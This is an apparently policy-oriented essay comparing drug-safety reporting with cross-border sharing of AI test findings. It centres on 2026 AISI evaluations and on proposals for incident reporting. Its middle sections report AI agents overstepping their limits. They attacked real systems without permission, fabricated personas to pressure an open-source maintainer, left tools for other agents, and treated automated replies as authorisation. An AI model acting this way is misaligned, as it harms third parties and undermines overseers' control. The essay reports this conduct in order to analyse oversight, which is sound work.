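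Death rates suggest that treatment may have improved. Of the 45 early patients in Brazete and colleagues' review of the AstraZeneca vaccine, 44 per cent died. By 8 July, American officials had confirmed 38 cases after Janssen's vaccine, and four of those patients (about 11 per cent) had died, according to *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events Among Adult Recipients*. Better treatment is only one possible reason for the difference, because the vaccines were not the same and doctors tend to publish the worst cases of a new illness first.

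### What the suspensions cost

A suspension leaves people unprotected for longer. By the Winton Centre's figures, a one-week delay for 100,000 people in their sixties would mean about one more admission to intensive care at the March infection level and eight at the winter peak. If those people then get the same vaccine a week later, the delay will not have prevented any clots. A delay helps only if officials use the time to choose a different vaccine for some people or to teach doctors how to treat the clotting illness.

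The larger fear was that people would stop trusting vaccines. *AstraZeneca vaccine benefits increase with age*, a 2021 news report in Medical Xpress, says that public confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine "has taken a blow", but gives no figures. Tran Kiem and colleagues assumed in their model that France could give 100,000 doses of this vaccine a day, but actual use levelled off at 30,000 to 50,000 throughout May and June. They describe French residents as increasingly reluctant to take it.

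These are dose counts from one country, with no comparison group, so they can't show that the suspension caused the reluctance. News of the deaths might have put people off anyway, just as French sales of Diane-35 fell before its suspension took effect. The age limit had also left fewer people eligible for the vaccine. Use of mRNA vaccines in France rose over the same two months, so the wider campaign continued despite the reluctance to take this vaccine. To isolate the effect of the suspension, researchers would need to survey people before and after mid-March, in countries that suspended the vaccine and in countries such as Britain that did not.

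The opposing argument is that people trust a system more when they can see it react to bad news, and may doubt later reassurances if officials carry on as usual. This is plausible, but the French figures don't test it either. The American pause is probably the easiest to defend, because officials explained its purpose and ended it after ten days. In Europe, governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on different days and then brought it back for different age groups, so people following the news could reasonably conclude that nobody knew whether it was safe.

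That person might also have lived in a country with no other vaccine. Many poorer countries depended on AstraZeneca's because it was cheap and could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator. People there could read about the suspensions in Denmark and Germany, but their governments could not offer them an mRNA vaccine instead.

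## How AI test findings cross borders in 2026

In April 2021 American officials recognised six clotting cases as a probable vaccine side effect because European regulators had just published findings on a similar vaccine. The best-known AI warnings of 2026 also went from Europe to the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from American companies and found that some would attack people and systems they had no permission to target. AISI, which cannot ban a model, passes its findings to the developers, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

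### The July test that reached real people

On 25 July 2026 AISI began a routine evaluation in which AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, had to break into a simulated computer network. To measure the models at their most capable, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped every run within about an hour.

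AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs | Unauthorised actions |
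|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence. The five models had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would have about a 1 in 13 chance of not misbehaving in any of nine. The rule of three also requires independent runs, and these weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, faulty task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

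Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. It has also contacted other affected people. OpenAI published its own account on 4 August, which says AISI told it about the problem on 3 August, six days after discovering it (OpenAI, 2026). The date AISI told Anthropic is not public, and neither is whether the American government or any other foreign government heard before everyone else. AISI's report does not list any foreign government among those it notified.

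The warning went from AISI, a British public body, to the American companies, much as the first warnings about thalidomide went to the manufacturers. It took days instead of months, and AISI also published its findings. A government official in Nairobi or Tokyo could read them when the public did, but had no duty to respond.

OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including when to allow internet access and how testers should report incidents. AISI said it would restrict internet access more tightly, monitor its tests as they run, and arrange an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. No government appears to have restricted either model because of the incident.

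AISI had itself been slow to respond to a public warning. Its test began in the same week that OpenAI's models made news by attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI had opened the connection deliberately. But AISI concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. Even a specialist institute may need time to see that public news applies to its own work.

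### Replaying the incident

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record of the incident, and the model began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83 per cent is higher than the 21 per cent in the table because each replay began after the model's earlier attempts had failed, whereas the original runs started from scratch.

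The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI researchers edited the summary of the work so far to make clear to the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The model often stated that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

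Drug assessors can't rerun an adverse reaction, because they can't return a patient to their exact condition before the first dose. With AI, two organisations could rerun the same event within three months and compare how several models behaved. But both already had the model, and another government that doubted the result would have needed Anthropic's permission to repeat the experiment.

Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but it is the company's assessment of its own safeguards.

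### The September finding on GPT-6 Astra

The July test became an incident, but AISI's next major finding came from a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's programs rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

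When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that Astra was allowed to attack only the listed local systems, it still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI considers the study's main weakness to be that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, which could bias the result either way. A model might attack more freely if it infers that nobody can be hurt, or behave better if it infers that it may be watched. Later work on Mythos 5 makes the first possibility less reassuring, because that model also tended to treat real targets as simulated.

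AISI tested Astra before its public release but did not publish the finding until 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model. It is not public when OpenAI received AISI's results or whether the company changed anything because of them. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block this kind of attack, so ordinary users faced less risk than the 29.2 per cent figure suggests. Still, a foreign agency deciding whether to let its staff use the model would have wanted the result at the start of September.

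### A warning for possible victims in December

AISI's finding of 1 December drew a quick public response from another part of the British government. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

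The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, had helped review the network's design. In a post accompanying AISI's results, it urged organisations to reassess their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists its advice, which includes taking unnecessary services off the internet and dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The NCSC also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulated company had no security staff to fight back, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a configuration fault gave them an easier start than AISI intended.

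This resembles the advice that American doctors received in 2021 on treating vaccine-related clots. Such advice protects people whether or not the product stays in use, so a government can give it without any power over the developer. It also works in other countries, since a hospital in Canada can follow it. The NCSC could prepare its post alongside AISI's because they had worked together on the test. A foreign security agency that first read about the result on 1 December would have had to start its own assessment that day.

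### Who gets to test the models

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). The limits of the voluntary system became obvious in September 2026.

AISI confirmed the first refusal in a letter published that month, which the Indian Express reported. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a new model, Mythos 5.1.

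The evidence for a wider restriction is weaker. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had responded to questions when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered the story.

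An unnamed senior American official defended the request to Politico as the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, American testers must also have gone first with GPT-6 Astra, and AISI still tested that model before release. The September request may therefore have meant a delay for AISI rather than a ban. But a delay matters if the company releases the model in the meantime, because any problem AISI then finds will already have reached users.

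On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

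His statement is less conclusive than it seems. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI's December results show that it received a newer OpenAI model, but whether it has received Mythos 5.1 is not public. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

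The American caution is defensible because a model that can break into company networks is dangerous to pass around, and AISI's July test showed that an outside tester can cause an incident of its own. But AISI has been making important findings, and a second examiner is most useful when it doesn't have to wait for the first to finish.

AISI has no power to demand a model from its developer, but the American government has shown it can pressure developers. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

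This was closer to a suspended marketing authorisation than anything AISI can impose. One government's decision removed a product from users in every country, and people abroad had no procedure for seeing the evidence or challenging it.

### The Network shares methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could, in principle, pass test findings between its ten members. It links AI institutes or government offices in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

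The Network's new name describes its work accurately. A joint exercise in July 2025 aimed to improve methods for testing agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on defining a test's purpose, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper records.

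The Network's published work includes no arrangement for members to warn each other that a named model has done something dangerous, and nothing like the drug regulators' monthly confidential meeting. Members may well talk privately, but in February 2026 they still listed what information evaluators should share as an open question, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute has since argued for being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding details that would help someone misuse a model. That is sensible advice on what to publish, but institutes also need to decide what to tell each other in confidence.

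The methods are still useful. If two institutes test the same model with different time limits or instructions, one may report a danger that the other misses, and neither can tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test. The Network's document should reduce such misunderstandings. But a shared method, like the E2B format for case reports, is of little use unless members also agree to send each other their results.

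Individual members do share findings on named models with each other. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. By the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI also signed an agreement with Australia in May 2026 that covers research findings as well as methods.

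The latest published example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes released on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, which the institutes ran with safeguards off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block either task.

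One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so it would help if another institute repeated the test. If the model is open-weight, that institute wouldn't need anyone's permission. Institutes can share everything about such a model, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### What governments have promised since October

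Several governments made new commitments in the autumn of 2026, mostly in response to that summer's incidents. Some of these commitments cover test findings, while others cover only incidents.

| Commitment | Covers test findings? | Binding? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US demand for incident reports, 9 October | No, only incidents | The White House calls it an obligation but has announced no penalty | US federal officials |
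| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | Yes, in general terms | No legal duty announced | The two governments |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Partly | No | The public for non-sensitive findings; no recipient named for warnings |
| EU serious-incident reporting | No, unless the test itself causes serious harm | Yes, for developers | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

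The UK–Canada partnership comes closest to an exchange of findings. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and on emerging risks. They will share "sensitive reporting" through channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" coordinated tests.

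The announcement sets no deadlines, unlike the 2007 plan between the European and American medicines regulators. It also leaves open whether AISI may pass on information that a developer gave it in confidence. The FDA had to change its own rules before it could share confidential company data, and AISI may find this harder because developers who object to sharing can stop supplying models.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has more signatories and makes vaguer promises. Its signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That would cover the headline rates in AISI's September finding, but probably not the transcripts another institute would need to check them.

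The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include a test finding. They promise to strengthen existing arrangements and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they don't promise to send anyone such signals.

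Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, as did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only four of the Network's ten members signed. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta and Moonshot AI.

The American absence matters less because Anthropic and OpenAI signed for themselves, but it would matter a great deal if Washington again asked them to hold something back. A week later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries, but that declaration addresses a different subject. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes it as a commitment to protect AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains.

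On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. Officials had processed none of them. The next day the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose such incidents and correct them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force considers this a national security obligation but had not said how it would enforce it.

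Emil Michael, a senior defence official, then got the job of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

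AISI's July event would presumably count as an incident under the American demand, since a model acted against real people. The September and December findings would not, although they may be a better guide to what is coming. The demand also covers only reports from companies to Washington. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the affected government was Australia's, and the announced process includes no step for telling it.

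Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed with the White House on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may well produce test findings, but the companies have not said whether any government will see them.

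Only the European duty is clearly law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model attacks simulated targets in 29 per cent of test runs, no such harm has occurred, so the developer need not report the result as a serious incident.

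OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, but officials in California, which has its own reporting law, said the attack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The European rules don't require an independent investigation after a report, whereas PRAC assesses drug signals itself.

Singapore has proposed a voluntary international pilot that would also accept reports of near misses. For now, companies decide "how, when, and what to report" (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, late November 2026). Even under the EU's binding rule, the developer is usually the first to judge whether an event was serious enough to report.

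## Which parts of the drug-safety system carry over to AI

AI institutes could copy several parts of the drug-safety system without new laws. They could agree on a common report format, give each other advance notice of announcements and, if developers consent, exchange confidential findings. Requiring developers to report test findings would need legislation, and settling disagreements between countries in a binding way would need a treaty. A pooled database would help mainly with harm from real use.

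### What the published proposals borrow

Researchers who design reporting systems for AI often borrow from medicine, but mostly from the parts that operate within one country. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) start from the FDA's adverse-event database, its MedWatch reporting system and the American vaccine database. They want developers to report certain severe events, while users and others could report anything else voluntarily. They argue that the list of severe events should start short because broad criteria overwhelm an agency with minor reports.

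In their system, a report follows an event that has actually happened. They see this as an advantage because it gives a company less discretion than a request to assess its own risks. But the system would probably exclude AISI's September finding on GPT-6 Astra, which came from a simulation. They discuss sharing between authorities only among American agencies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends adverse-event reporting and points to the same American systems.

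Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries and identified seven design choices, such as who reports, whether they have to, and what the recipient does next. They distinguish "incidents", which are events that caused harm or nearly did, from "issues", which are conditions that could lead to an incident, such as a dangerous capability. Before an issue has caused any harm or near miss, only testing can reveal it, so testers may need a different reporting channel from the public's. Their catalogue of reporting systems leaves out VigiBase, since every pharmaceutical example is American and the only systems that run between governments come from nuclear power and aviation.

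Of the proposals, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) fits test findings best, though it borrows least from medicine. It mentions healthcare only in passing, as an industry with established reporting habits. It proposes that developers report safety-test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities whether or not anyone has been harmed. The reports would go to governments, outside experts and developers that also contribute reports. Some of the people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind, so it also gives an idea of what people inside a developer thought workable. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a similar system for the United States, in which a central office would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and groups of "responsible defenders" could prepare for them.

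Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, treat healthcare partly as a warning, because voluntary reporting there missed many incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and having an independent agency investigate serious cases.

Later work is more international. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the FDA's database and Europe's EudraVigilance as models for monitoring what deployed AI systems can do, and says they best suit joint monitoring by several countries. Other papers use models from outside drug safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) bases its early-warning proposal on the UN's climate panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the 1986 convention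 on early notification of nuclear accidents and the International Health Regulations.

None of these works contains a detailed comparison with the drug regulators' confidential meetings or the EU's binding procedure. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the drug cases and from how AI institutes work now, except where a point is credited to a named work.

### A common report format

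Drug regulators can read each other's case reports because they all receive reports of the same kind of event and describe it with the same vocabularies, but AI testers have no equivalent. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists standard definitions, report formats and assessment procedures among the things AI incident reporting lacks. Dixon and Frase found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm differently.

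A hypothetical example shows what a format for test findings would have to include. Suppose a Canadian institute tests a new model from an American developer, and the model attacks computer systems it has no permission to access in 30 of 100 runs. A Japanese institute tests the same model with a different set-up and sees the behaviour in 6 of 100 runs.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's standard formula for proportions, are 22 to 40 per cent for the Canadian result and 3 to 12 per cent for the Japanese one. The interval for the difference is 14 to 34 percentage points. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 attempts.

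Those figures hold only if the runs are independent. They would not be if each institute ran ten tasks ten times each and runs on the same task tended to end the same way. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The intervals widen to 14–53 per cent and 1–26 per cent, which overlap, and the choice of tasks could explain much of the gap.

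If the gap is real, quite ordinary differences in the set-up could still account for all of it:

| Possible difference | How it could produce 30 and 6 | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadians let each run last six hours, the Japanese one hour | A 6% chance per hour gives 1 − 0.94⁶, or about 31%, over six hours | Both results are right, and the danger grows the longer a user leaves the model working |
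| The Canadians switched off a filter that the Japanese left on | A filter that stops four attacks in five turns 30 into 6 | Ordinary users face the lower rate, unless someone gets round the filter |
| The Canadians counted attempted attacks, the Japanese only successful ones | 24 of the 30 attempts failed | The model behaved the same way in both tests |
| The developer changed the model between the tests | The rate fell from 30% to 6% | The Canadian result no longer describes the model on sale |
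| The model recognised the Japanese test as a simulation more often | The counts can't show this | Either rate could be misleading about real use |

A foreign official who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart. To explain the gap, each institute's report would need to contain:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and any later change the developer has disclosed;
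- the safeguards that the tester switched off or left on;
- the instructions, the number of different tasks and the result of every run on each one;
- the tools and internet access the model had, and the limits on time, computing power and attempts;
- the definition of the behaviour, the method of scoring it, and any runs the tester discarded;
- any sign that the model suspected a test;
- the names of those who may see the report, and a contact who can supply transcripts.

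Most of an AI test finding would fit into coded fields like those of a drug case report, except for the instructions and any comments from the model. The institutes in the International Network already work together on test methods, and they could agree on such a form without a parliament's approval.

With access to the model, the two institutes could also settle the question faster than drug regulators usually can. Japan's investigators needed years of prescription data and patient surveys to separate the effects of oseltamivir from those of the flu. Each institute could run the other's set-up, then change one feature at a time. Testing five features with 100 runs each would take 500 runs. A typical successful run in AISI's December tests cost $168 to $429, depending on the model, so the 500 runs might cost between $84,000 and $215,000.

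### A pooled database

Countries pool drug reports because each one has only a few cases of a rare reaction, but an AI institute that wants more cases can run the test again. Adding up results from different tests can also mislead. The two institutes' combined results come to 36 in 200, or 18 per cent, which is not the rate under either set-up. Disproportionality analysis would not work either, because it needs reports on thousands of products as a background, and there are only a few dozen frontier models.

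A shared index of findings would still be useful even if the details stayed confidential. An official in Nairobi could look up a model and learn that two institutes had tested it and got different results.

Pooling makes much more sense for harm from real use. VigiBase has always lacked the number of people using each drug, a weakness that AI could avoid. Gailmard and colleagues accept that their proposed system would have the same weakness without usage figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how analysts then can't tell a more harmful AI system from one that more people use.

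Developers can count how often people use the models they host. Suppose one model has 40 incident reports from 200 million sessions and another has 10 from 20 million. The second has a quarter as many reports but 2.5 times as many per session. Governments would have to obtain usage figures along with the incident reports to make that comparison. Even then, they would not know how many incidents went unreported, and nobody can count the sessions of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

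Test findings have a denominator, the number of test runs, but the resulting rate does not predict how often the public will be harmed. A model that attacks in 30 per cent of runs designed to provoke an attack will not attack for 30 per cent of its users. It may also behave badly in ways that no tester thought of. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that testing before release cannot find every risk, because models have repeatedly surprised their developers after release. A useful database would therefore link each test finding to incident reports on the same version of the model, so that investigators could check whether the tests had predicted those incidents.

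Such a database would also need more than voluntary reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody has to contribute to existing AI incident databases and that these databases cannot easily exchange data.

### A duty on developers to report to every government

Drug companies report serious reactions within 15 days because each regulator controls access to its own market and the rule defines precisely when that period begins. Neither condition holds for AI test findings. In 2023, leading American developers voluntarily promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities, among other things (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The promise sets no deadline and does not specify which governments should be informed.

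A drug company's time limit for reporting starts once it has four details: a patient, a reporter, a drug and a reaction. Legislators could adapt these for AI. The equivalents might be an identifiable version of a model, an identifiable tester, a described set-up and an observed behaviour from an agreed list, none of which requires anyone to have been harmed.

The list would need careful drafting. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then did not report breaches of encrypted data even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. An AI law that exempted "simulated" attacks could create a similar loophole, since most dangerous test findings come from simulations. Wei and Heim also suggest that a developer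 could send a short first report of a severe incident and add the details after investigating. This would also work for test findings.

Deciding who should receive the reports is harder. A drug company reports to the countries where it sells the drug, but people almost anywhere can use a model over the internet, including in countries with no AI institute. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Applied strictly, these criteria would exclude many poorer countries, much as the drug regulators' monthly meeting does. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that countries must build their own reporting systems before they can coordinate internationally. The IAEA generally expects countries to have their own reporting systems before they join its incident reporting system for nuclear power plants.

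A developer could send the full report to institutes that can handle it and a short warning to every other government, with advice on protecting hospitals and other likely targets. Waiting for every country to build an institute would leave most of the world uninformed for years.

In the constructed example, both institutes would normally report to the developer. The developer might then be the only party that knows both results, as Distillers was in November 1961 when it had reports from both McBride and Lenz. No general rule requires the developer to tell the institute in Ottawa what the one in Tokyo found.

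### Confidentiality arrangements

The FDA can send a company's confidential data to a foreign regulator without the company's consent if this serves public health. Most AI institutes can't risk this, because they depend on developers for access to the next model. They would need agreements with developers that name the foreign institutes allowed to receive findings, or a law that grants them access and lets them share findings. They also need a safe way to send the material, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pointed out about the British and American institutes.

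A leaked transcript could also show a criminal how to break into a hospital. Wei and Heim distinguish information about security weaknesses, which is risky to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need in order to learn. A finding like the Canadian one belongs to both categories.

Kolt and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call differential disclosure. A developer would give each recipient only the information it needs, and might tell some government agencies about a dangerous capability but not others. For the Canadian finding, the public could see the attack rate and advice on defence, other institutes could see the set-up, and only the staff repeating the test would get the transcripts.

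Governments may be the greater obstacle. A government whose spies could use a model's hacking skill has a reason to hide the finding from other countries, and can classify it as a state secret. Drug regulators rarely have such a strong reason to hide a drug's liver risk. Even close allies will share selectively. The Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use, for example, exclude Japan. An arrangement between Canada and Japan would, like the FDA's, permit sharing without requiring it.

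### Advance notice of action

Drug regulators tell each other about planned measures so that each can prepare answers for worried doctors. This is probably the easiest part to copy, because an AI institute needs no power over a model to tell other institutes what it is about to publish. If the Canadian institute told its Japanese counterpart about a finding a few days before publication, the Japanese institute could compare the Canadian test set-up with its own and have advice ready for Japanese companies.

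A monthly meeting would be too slow, however. AISI published results on GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Institutes would need someone on call and deadlines for replying, perhaps like the 24-hour limit that European and American regulators set for urgent requests in 2007.

Advance notice also carries a risk for AI that it does not carry for medicines. If a government's plan to restrict an open-weight model leaked, people who wanted to use the model for attacks could download it first.

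Existing measures of cooperation tend to assess only whether channels for it exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes rating countries on whether they belong to emergency-response networks, have agreements to share information on AI risks, issue joint safety guidance and take part in joint exercises. These criteria are useful, but a country could score well on all of them and still fail to respond to a warning.

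### Where the finding stops

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes exchange reports, repeat each other's tests and find that the time limit explains nearly all of the gap. They then agree that, without its filters, the model attacks outside systems in about 30 per cent of six-hour runs.

A European drug signal at this stage would go to PRAC, which would have to adopt a recommendation. If it led to a referral, the dispute would end in a common decision. With the AI finding, the developer can retrain the model or decide that its filters are enough. The institutes can publish. Either government can warn hospitals, and the American government can put pressure on the developer, as it did in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU's duty to report serious incidents does not apply, because nobody has come to harm. Nobody has to decide by a certain date whether the model should stay in use,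 or even explain a decision to do nothing.

The EU was able to settle the dispute over Diane-35 because its members share a market, a treaty, courts and a committee of assessors. AI institutes outside the EU share none of these. They could create a joint panel of assessors fairly quickly, since their staff already work on test methods together, but only governments can agree to be bound by its conclusions.

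The need for a common decision may be greater for AI. When France suspended Diane-35, French women stopped taking it whatever Germany did. If Canada blocked an AI model, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a Canadian hospital. The user doesn't have to be a criminal, either. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal even though no one in Australia had chosen to use it.

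But the countries whose consent matters most have shown little interest in binding decisions. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign even the voluntary Paris Declaration. A binding decision also could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Drug regulators can tolerate disagreement because each one's decision mainly affects patients at home, and because published reasons let outsiders compare the decisions. Institutes should also tolerate differences in how they test and what they conclude. If the institutes in Ottawa and Tokyo had agreed beforehand to limit runs to one hour, both would have reported about 6 per cent, and neither would have learned that longer runs are much more dangerous.

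Differences in how governments respond to a warning are harder to accept, because a permissive country puts its neighbours at risk as well as itself. Even without a treaty, governments could at least promise to answer serious warnings within a set time and give reasons. A government could still make a bad decision, but it would have to justify that decision to other countries that might be harmed.

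### Objections to the comparison

Drug regulators also use laboratory evidence, which weakens the objection that they respond to sick patients, whereas an institute would be asking foreign governments to worry about a laboratory result. The EMA's definition of a signal includes evidence from experiments, and Somers's experiments on rabbits helped to confirm what thalidomide did to babies. But a laboratory result does need to be clearly labelled as one. In the example, a newspaper that reported "the model attacks people 30 per cent of the time" would be wrong, and if an institute sent out many such results without context, people would soon stop reading them.

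Models also change much faster than medicines. PRAC can take four months to settle a signal when it needs more data, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. Yet a finding can remain useful after the model is replaced. AISI's December tests found the same hacking skill in GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so a result on one was a good reason to test the other. But a developer may also fix the behaviour in an update. Institutes should therefore treat a finding as evidence about one version and repeat the test on the next, which again depends on access.

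Kolt and colleagues warn that if developers must disclose the results of safety tests, some may avoid running rigorous ones. Drug companies can't do this, because they must run trials before they can sell a drug. Britain and the United States impose no comparable requirement on AI developers, so a reporting duty alone could give them a reason to test less.

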